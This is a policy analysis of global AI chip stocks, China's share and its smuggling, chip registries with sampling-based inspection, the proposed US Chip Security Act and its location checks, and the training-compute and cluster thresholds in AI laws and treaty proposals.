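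A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first estimate cites a government speech that put China's computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It is about 10% of the 16 million H100e then operating worldwide.

If the two official figures are comparable, China added about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. McGuire's median scenario for Huawei would account for a little under half of that, and Nvidia's legal H200 sales for perhaps a tenth. Chips delivered late in 2025, other Chinese makers and smuggling could account for the rest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be roughly 1 million H100e if they were all H100s. The ministry's count may also be too high.

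China's official growth rate is nearly the same as the world's, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.6-fold a year. On these figures, China's share of the installed base has stayed roughly steady over the past year. That is hard to reconcile with the larger American share of recent deliveries unless other countries' shares fell, or the ministry's total includes a lot of computing power that Epoch AI's doesn't.

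The main estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | China has just over 5% of the world total, through 2025 | Cumulative sales, by owner |
| Epoch AI, customs records | China has about 10% of the world total, since 2022 | Cumulative sales, by country |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.8 million H100e, through 2025 | Cumulative sales plus rented capacity |
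| ChinaTalk, from use | 2.8 million H100e | Stock, including rented capacity |
| Chinese industry ministry | About 2.6 million H100e, September 2026 | Stock, loosely defined |
| McGuire, aggressive scenario | Huawei makes 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025, 2% in 2027 | Annual flow, two companies |
| IFP, ban without smuggling | The United States acquires 31 times as much as China in 2026 | Annual flow, two countries |

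### One order of 1.3 million H20s

In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had outstanding orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP urged the US government to stop the shipments, pointing out that they would more than double the roughly 1 million H20s already in China. A defender of the sale could have replied that the orders made up less than 2% of the AI computing power sold worldwide that year.

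| The order compared with | Measure | Size of the order |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million H20s already in China | Stock of one model, in chips | 130% |
| ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e in China through 2025 | Cumulative sales in one country | 11% |
| More than 10 million H100e sold worldwide in 2025 | Annual flow | Under 2% |

At 0.15 H100e each, 1.3 million H20s equal 195,000 H100e. By IFP's later figures for American output, that is about 1.5% of what US firms would produce in 2025.

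The first comparison makes the order look big partly because it leaves out every other kind of chip in China. It also depends on an unreliable count. ChinaTalk later estimated that Chinese buyers had obtained about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, which would make the order an increase of less than 90%. Some of those 1.5 million chips may have been part of the order.

The last comparison makes the order look small because it sets a purchase by three companies against the whole world's purchases and uses a unit that suits training. IFP calculates that an H20 runs models 20% faster than an H100. For that work, 1.3 million H20s would do as much as about 1.6 million H100s, eight times the number given by the conversion to H100e. Buyers wanted the H20 mainly for running models, so the 2% figure seriously understates what they would have gained.

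The US government soon told Nvidia that exporting H20s to China required a licence, and most of the order probably never arrived. The choice of comparison also matters for the H200. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, but would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

### The effect of a full cut-off

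Suppose that China has 1.6 million H100e, a tenth of the 16 million in operation worldwide, and that its supply stops completely. No chips arrive by any route, Chinese factories make none, and none of the existing chips fail. If the world's stock grows g-fold a year, then after t years

China's share = 10% ÷ gᵗ

At 2.5-fold annual growth, the share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, although China still has the same number of working chips.

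The share depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3.3-fold a year, the rate since 2022 that Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the share would be 3% after one year and 0.9% after two. At 1.3-fold, it would still be almost 6% after two years. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends largely on how fast everyone else is buying, which the country imposing it doesn't fully control. If 3% of accelerators failed permanently each year, the two-year figure would fall only from 1.6% to 1.5%.

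Export controls can't immediately stop production in Chinese factories, so the next table adds Huawei's output from McGuire's median scenario, about 0.6 million H100e in the first year and 1 million in the second.

| Years after the cut-off | World stock, H100e | China, no new chips | Share | China, with Huawei's output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 million | 1.6 million | 10% | 1.6 million | 10% |
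| 1 | 40 million | 1.6 million | 4% | 2.2 million | 5.6% |
| 2 | 100 million | 1.6 million | 1.6% | 3.2 million | 3.2% |

With Huawei producing chips, China's share falls by two-thirds in two years while its total computing power doubles. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the controls are meant to reduce China's share or to limit its total computing power.

### A relative lead or a fixed limit

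Some supporters of export controls want the United States to stay as far ahead of China as possible. McGuire describes the purpose of the chip restrictions as maximising the American AI advantage over China, and IFP writes of keeping the largest possible lead in total computing power. Annual flows are a good guide for this aim, because the lead grows whenever the ratio of American to Chinese acquisitions is higher than the ratio of their existing stocks. If the United States has five times China's stock, a year in which it acquires 12 times as much as China widens the lead, and a year in which it acquires 4 times as much narrows it. Officials need one reasonable estimate of the stocks to know what ratio new acquisitions must exceed, but after that they can mostly follow sales.

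The argument for this aim is that frontier training quickly outgrows existing hardware. McGuire reports that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a country's current stock of chips could complete such a run in three months today and the stock stopped growing, a frontier run would take more than twelve months a year later and more than four years the year after that. Cutting off new supply could therefore push a country out of frontier training within a year or two, even if it kept all its existing chips.

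Controls can also aim to keep a country from doing a particular thing at all, in which case its share of the world total doesn't matter. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) lists military planning, intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons among the uses that worry US officials. A system that is good enough for one of those uses remains good enough when American companies buy more chips.

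A fixed limit is much harder to enforce through sales alone. ChinaTalk's 128,000-H100e training cluster would use only 8% of a stock frozen at 1.6 million H100e. If 3% of the chips failed permanently each year, China would still have almost 1.4 million H100e after five years, enough for more than ten such clusters. Better software would also let the same chips do more. A government that wanted to prevent work on that scale would have to know how many chips China has, where they are, and how many of them its companies can connect.

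US rules already contain one limit of this kind, which forbids exports of certain chips to China for use in a "supercomputer" above a set size. IFP calculates that size as roughly 2,700 H20s. The buyers of the 1.3 million H20s would have needed about 500 separate data centres to stay within the limit, which IFP thought very unlikely because AI companies gain so much from putting their chips together. But the limit applies to what buyers build after delivery, which sales figures don't measure. IFP inferred from Tencent's description of a model it had trained that the company had probably already exceeded the limit.

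The two aims can lead to different judgements of the same policy. Selling China a modest number of chips each year, fewer than its current share of the world's purchases, would steadily lower its share. That would satisfy someone who wanted only a bigger lead. Someone who wanted to keep China below 2 million H100e would object to every sale, and could fairly reply that China's stock had kept growing while its share fell, which the share figures didn't show.

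### Stockpiles

Buyers often know that a ban is coming, so the ban can increase a country's stock of chips before it starts to limit it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions hoarding Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral. Chinese companies also bought about 116,000 H800s, which are nearly as good as H100s, before the United States restricted the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek used largely H800s and H20s to train V3 and R1, the models that surprised American officials in early 2025. Legal H800 sales had ended more than a year earlier, so an official tracking only annual sales would have missed the H800s.

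The delay can be even longer for chip components. Patel's team estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the silicon pieces that do the calculating, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung delivered 7 million of those between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls on such memory, and 31 December, when companies had to comply in full. IFP says news of the controls had leaked nearly six months before they took effect.

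Patel and colleagues calculate that the memory is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Those would equal about 1.2 million H100e, more than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. A count of accelerators leaves out such parts until Huawei assembles them, and then includes them as Chinese production. Some were counted in 2024, when Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends, but many were still in storage at the end of that year. According to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

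Anyone who assumed Chinese factories could sustain Huawei's 2025 output would probably overestimate output in later years. Patel's team expected the stored dies to last about nine months from September 2025 and the foreign memory to run short by the end of that year. To estimate China's future stock, analysts would have to count the remaining parts as well as the finished chips.

Finished chips can also be held outside mainland China. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's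 *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

It isn't clear who owns the chips in storage. At 2025 prices they would be worth $13 billion to $18 billion, more than five times the licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sales yet, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high. If they exist and Beijing lets them all in, computing power on the mainland could rise by 600,000 H100e, a third of ChinaTalk's total for chips in China, without another chip leaving the United States or Taiwan.

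## How a chip registry keeps its count

Sales records can't show who now owns the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, but a chip registry could. Sellers and owners would keep it up to date, and inspectors would compare it with the chips they found. For each owner, the registry works as a ledger:

opening stock + chips received − chips transferred − chips retired = expected stock

A hypothetical cloud company in Thailand starts the year with 20,000 accelerators. It receives 8,000 new ones, sells 3,000 old ones and scraps 1,000. It should therefore have 24,000 at the end of the year, but inspectors find 23,700.

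The company now has to account for the 300 missing chips, whose serial numbers are in the registry. Their absence doesn't prove smuggling, since some may be at a repair shop and the company may have sold others last week without reporting it yet. The company's purchase total for the year wouldn't reveal the gap, because it would be 8,000 even if those chips had gone to China.

| Entry | Who would report it | How it could go wrong |
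|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The owner | The owner leaves out chips it wants to hide |
| Chips received | The seller and the buyer | A front company places the order |
| Chips transferred | The old owner and the new one | One of them reports months late |
| Chips retired | The owner | The owner reports working chips as scrapped |
| Chips found | Inspectors | The owner shows them fakes or swaps serial numbers |

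Transfers are fairly easy to check because the seller and the buyer both report them. If the seller reports in March and the buyer in June, the registry lists no owner for the chips for three months, but officials can see the mismatch and ask about it.

Retirements are harder to check because only the owner reports them. Published failure rates range from under 1% to 13% a year, so an inflated figure wouldn't stand out. If 3% of the company's 24,000 chips failed and it reported 5%, it could remove 480 working chips from the ledger in a year. A registry could reduce this risk by requiring owners to send scrapped chips to an approved recycler, who would check the serial numbers and destroy the chips. Otherwise a workshop in another country could repair a chip that the registry had listed as failed.

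### Shavit's directory of chip owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a registry as part of a scheme for enforcing rules on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and inspectors would read these records on a random sample of chips. Inspectors can only draw a fair sample from a complete list, so the scheme needs a directory of who owns every chip.

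The count would start at the factories that can make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient training chips. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen worldwide. Monitors would count their output and follow the silicon to the companies that cut and package it. If any went missing on the way, the last company to hold it would be responsible. The registry would link each finished chip's number to its first owner and record any later resale or damage. If an owner reported losing a large number of chips, or destroying them beyond recognition, officials could investigate whether it was lying.

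An inspector would ask to see a particular chip and check its serial number. Chipmakers often burn this number into the chip in a form readable both on the chip and through software, which makes it harder for an owner to sell a working H100 and put its label on a broken one. The inspector would also look for signs of tampering. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

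Shavit modelled the scheme on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors therefore have to check how owners use equipment they are legally allowed to have. Shavit also suggests monitoring key chipmaking machines by video, as inspectors do in nuclear fuel production. Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because each has its own number, while uranium often comes as a gas or powder that inspectors have to measure. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect.

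Proposals that deal only with smuggling are more modest. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited but likely to grow, and proposed six measures against it. CNAS later suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could then record chips received and transferred in the ledger. It still wouldn't know what owners had at the start or what they later scrapped, so it couldn't calculate how many chips should be running. CNAS also wanted Congress to reward whistleblowers. They might expose false reports of scrapping, because data-centre staff would know which machines still worked.

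### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can find out whether chips are missing without checking all of them. If a share m of the listed chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random, then

probability of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 1% of the registered chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 299 checks all do so is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

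| Share of listed chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An owner missing 37% of its chips, the gap between Megaspeed's recorded imports and its inventory, would probably fail within the first seven checks.

The calculation assumes that every listed chip is equally likely to be chosen, that the owner can't prepare for the choice, and that inspectors can recognise a fake. The total number of chips hardly matters once it is large, so 299 checks are enough whether the owner has 100,000 chips or 10 million. For an owner with only 1,000 chips, 258 checks are enough.

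The assumption of equal chances is easy to break. Inspectors would save a lot of travel by checking 100 chips at each of three sites. But if an owner has 100 sites of equal size and all the missing chips come from one of them, the inspectors have only a 3% chance of visiting that site.

Inspectors can also find every chip they check and still miss a lot of smuggling. If they check 299 chips in a country with 1 million and find them all, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% are missing, but that could still be almost 10,000 chips.

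Checks of listed chips also can't reveal chips that the owner never registered. To find those, inspectors have to choose chips at a data centre and look them up in the registry. They first need to know that the data centre exists, perhaps from its power use or cooling equipment.

Shavit's proposal needs larger samples because inspectors also have to find at least one chip used in a forbidden training run. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days of its end. Catching a run about 400 times larger would take only 60 checks a year, because such a run has to use many more chips or last much longer.

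Shavit also estimated how many checks it would take to detect training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Those 10 million chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s, close to the 31 million H100e that the earlier extrapolation gives for September 2026. The estimate would therefore fit the present installed base well if every chip could keep the necessary records. The number of checks grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so at 2.5-fold annual growth the same job would take about 580 inspectors a year later. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would cut that to 58.

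### Chips sold before the registry starts

A registry of new sales starts empty, although millions of chips are already running. If no chips retire, its coverage after one year equals the one-year share, 1 − 1/g. After t years of steady growth,

share covered by the registry = 1 − g⁻ᵗ

| Years after the start | Covered at 2.5-fold growth | Covered at 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 23% |
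| 2 | 84% | 41% |
| 3 | 94% | 54% |

Retirement would raise these figures. If every chip retired at exactly three years old, coverage would reach 100% in the third year at either growth rate.

Fast growth in computing power raises the share that a registry of new sales covers, even if none of the older chips are registered. If a registry had recorded every sale since the end of 2025 and the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the registry would cover 84% of it by the end of 2027. But almost all of the 16 million H100e already in operation when the registry began could still be running outside it.

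Shavit points out that unregistered chips limit how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 unregistered H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, 30 times the size of the runs that Shavit's 232 inspectors would look for. Yet those chips would make up only 0.1% of a world total of 100 million H100e. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme requires. By the end of 2025, they had sold roughly 20 million.

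Who owns the unregistered chips may matter more than how many there are. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They presumably have good inventories and little reason to hide ordinary data-centre chips from the US government. If they declared the chips they already had, the share of computing power missing from the registry after two years would be under 5% instead of 16% with 2.5-fold annual growth, and 17% instead of 59% with 1.3-fold annual growth.

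The chips still missing from the registry would include most of those in China, among them the estimated 660,000 H100e smuggled there through 2025. If a country bought no new chips, its coverage would stay at zero even as worldwide coverage passed 90%. A registry of new sales could therefore cover nearly all the world's chips and still be useless for tracking those in the country its users most wanted to know about.

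An international agreement would have to begin with a declaration of existing chips and clusters. A 2023 US reporting duty for large clusters likewise covered computing power that companies already had. Governments could compare the declarations with chipmakers' shipping records, which should at least identify the first buyers. The opening declaration would need especially careful checking, because an owner who left out a chip without being caught would never have to account for it.

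### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that could create a partial registry. It would require certain exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. The text its sponsor offered for the annual defence bill would also let the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

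The department could require companies that design, make, sell, distribute or export the chips to supply information for this record. But the text says only that the department "may" keep the record, so a future administration could comply with the law without doing so. The department could also check the owner and location of a chip that "has been exported", but its power to demand information for the record refers to chips "being exported" or transferred. Companies might therefore dispute how much they had to report about chips that had been abroad for years.

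The bill doesn't require the department to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States. About 78% of new AI computing power went there in the first half of 2026, so even a complete record under the bill would cover at most the remaining 22% or so. This gap matters much less for catching smugglers, who mostly buy chips abroad, than for estimating the world's installed base. The requirement would apply to an American cloud company's used H100s if the company later exported them.

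The bill has become more flexible since lawmakers introduced it. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described it as making chipmakers include technology to verify a chip's location before export. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) still required each covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". Under the June 2026 text, the department can choose from several methods:

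| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Someone periodically checks the chips at the approved site | The owner may be able to prepare for the visit |
| Attestation | A US-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, confirms that all the chips are accounted for | Officials rely on the company's word |
| Location signal | The chip answers messages from a trusted server | A missing answer may have an innocent cause |

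The department can also approve other methods that give it "significant confidence". To use attestations, a US company would have to show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That would help with recording retired chips in the ledger, although the company would still be reporting on itself.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Huizenga. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee chair, Tim Scott, signalled his support for adding a group of chip export bills to the defence bill, according to Political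 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says negotiators expected to release the defence bill within days.

### Checking location by signal

A location signal works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends a reply signed with its own secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip isn't in mainland China, since even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. An owner could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but couldn't make the signal travel faster.

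This would let officials check every connected chip far more often than inspectors could visit, but it shares some weaknesses with a paper ledger. Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security. A smuggler who copied the chip's secret key could answer the checks from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in China. Inspectors might later find the damage, but they would first have to locate the chip.

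A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, offline or in storage. If 3% of 1 million exported chips failed each year, 30,000 a year would stop replying for innocent reasons, so officials would still need reliable records of retirements. The Huizenga text lets the department require a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be.

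Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips across their data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The tool estimates the chips' location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

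On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which gives it another way to check the tool's reports.

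### Cost, privacy and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this" but never putting it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical, but it doesn't show how well the tool would work against a determined smuggler.

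The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so the estimate doesn't appear to include a team of inspectors.

CBO also expects the cost of supplying information to be below $214 million a year for companies that don't need an export licence. This offers the industry only limited reassurance, because the estimate leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on audits or tracking. Under the law that CBO applies, new licence conditions don't count as mandates. Customers get Fleet Intelligence free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), but they may still have to pay staff to install and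 run it.

Another concern is that the same technology could let the US government spy on foreign data centres or switch off their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks need no kill switch, backdoor or hardware change. The June text supports much of this, since it doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes to chips, or anything that would meaningfully weaken their cybersecurity. The department would also have to consider how its rules fit with other countries' privacy laws.

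These protections don't remove the privacy problem entirely. A timed reply reveals little more than a chip's identity and rough location. But a government record of who uses each chip and where could be commercially sensitive, and an attacker might want to steal it. Audits raise a different concern, because inspectors have to enter the building.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that location checks would let American companies export more, since BIS could approve sales it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Huizenga's office, makes the same case and mentions larger, faster shipments to US partners. The June text calls for officials to recommend such changes but doesn't require the changes. It also lets the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and enough foreign chips outside the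 rules are available. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's criticism of the wider effort after lawmakers moved to put three export control measures into the defence bill.

Some supporters of tighter controls think the bill requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that audits need only be "periodic", while nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits so that owners can't move things beforehand. This is a serious weakness for a registry, because the 299-check calculation holds only if the owner can't prepare. The department could fix it by requiring unannounced visits when it writes the rules.

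Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require the first mechanisms, and could take about four years to require stronger ones. If the world's installed base grows 2.5-fold during that first year, from 40 million to 100 million H100e, another 60 million H100e could be in use before the requirement applied. If the United States kept its current share of new computing power, about 13 million of those would be outside the country.

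## Compute thresholds and the hardware behind them

The Chip Security Act would track where exported chips are, but the main laws on powerful AI models put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of calculations to train. These calculations are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part.

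Whether a training run crosses a threshold of this kind depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run, not directly on the installed base or annual sales. A company with 10,000 H100s can reach the same total compute as one with 100,000 if it trains for ten times as long, whether the chips are new, old or rented.

A cluster threshold applies to the combined operations per second of machines linked together in one place, so it depends on the installed stock. If a company adds 30,000 H100s to the same data centre every year, the site passes 10²⁰ operations per second in the fourth year, even though annual purchases stay constant. That rate takes about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

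A chip threshold, such as the limit of 4,800 TPP in US export rules, applies to the performance of one processor, so it doesn't depend on how many chips are installed or how many are sold each year.

| Rule | Threshold | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training run | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Training run | In force since January 2026 |
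| 2023 US executive order | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Training run | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2023 US executive order | 10²⁰ operations per second | Cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rules | 4,800 TPP | Chip | In force |

### The rules and their status

EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as part of the test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

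The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed several of its deadlines, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review). The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

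California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers that pass the threshold face the law's heaviest duties only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 used the same figure of 10²⁶. It required developers to tell the government about current or planned training runs of that size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports this use of thresholds as an early warning, and notes that no developer had officially reported a model that large as of July 2024.

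The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted only if its machines were in one data centre and joined by fast network links. Because the duty covered possession, it also applied to clusters built from chips bought before the order. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules but not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

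### From chips to a training run

The calculation that links hardware to a training-run threshold is

training operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 988 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it does about 3.07 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a developer that wants to reach 10²⁶ in that time needs

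10²⁶ ÷ (3.07 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,500 chips

With 50,000 H100s, the number the Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries, the run would take about 59 days. Reaching the EU threshold in 90 days would require 3,250 H100s.

| Hardware for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 32,500 |
| H100s, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 43,400 |
| H100s, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 16,300 |
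| B200s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 13,000 |
| H20s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 217,000 |

Unlike TPP, the training thresholds in the EU and California definitions don't adjust for bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach the threshold with half as many chips.

Companies that own no chips can also reach the threshold by renting them. Renting 32,500 H100s for 90 days would cost about $147 million at the December 2025 price of $2.10 an hour per chip. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $15 million, which many well-funded start-ups could afford.

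The same arithmetic offers a rough check on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the US order and Britain's voluntary system all rely on companies' own figures, with no independent way to verify them. If a company had 100,000 H100s and reported a 90-day run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a regulator could calculate that those chips were capable of about 3 × 10²⁶ in that time. The gap would be a good reason to ask for usage records, though it wouldn't prove the report false, since the company might have used most of the chips for something else.

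### How many developers could pass 10²⁶

The 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could have supported 492 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. How many owners could do such a run depends on how the chips are divided among them.

| Division of the 16 million H100e | Owners with enough for 10²⁶ in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Everyone has 32,500 | 492 |
| Five companies have 71%, and every other owner has 32,500 | 147 |
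| Five companies have 71%, and every other owner has 10,000 | 5 |
| Everyone has 30,000 | 0 |

The 71% is the actual share of the five big American technology companies, and this concentration sharply lowers the number of owners that could be above the threshold. The last row is a little artificial, because an owner with 30,000 chips could train for 98 days instead.

Counting owners also leaves out developers that rent, such as OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 54 times as much hardware as the calculation requires, and SpaceXAI, which had the least of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, had 19 times as much. No developer can put all its chips into one run, though. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments rather than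 final training runs. If a developer could put only a tenth of its chips into one run, it would need 325,000 H100e in total, and all five would still have enough.

Data on individual sites give a more direct count of the clusters above the US order's threshold. In Epoch AI's list of large data centres, 22 sites had passed 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second by the end of May 2026. Counting 8-bit operations instead would double the measured speed and raise the number of sites to 32. The 22 sites belong to nine named companies and one unidentified owner, so the change would add ten sites to a regulator's list but at most one owner.

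The true number of sites is probably higher, since the database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. But some sites may contain several separate clusters, each of which could fall below the threshold. Officials would have received this information directly under the revoked reporting duty.

### Thresholds in proposed treaties

A cluster threshold can also limit how quickly someone could carry out a forbidden training run. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the US order's threshold would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the two reporting duties were fairly well matched.

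Some proposals for international agreements go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which specify thresholds. These four would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of them would also restrict clusters. Miotti's would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and ban those above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's would regulate clusters from 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) and ban those above 10²⁰.

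Both proposals ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but a single cluster at Miotti's limit would need almost eight years to reach that total, compared with about 290 days at Aguirre's. Miotti's cluster limit would therefore prevent such a run in practice unless a developer secretly combined several sites. Inspectors could enforce the limit by counting chips.

Scher's proposal would regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. The chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have formed a million clusters of that size, so officials would need a nearly complete chip registry to find them all. A threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would cover few enough clusters for a small team to inspect.

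### How a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold that covers only the largest models when lawmakers write it soon covers many more. EU lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and four known models had passed it by the end of that year. The number rose to 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

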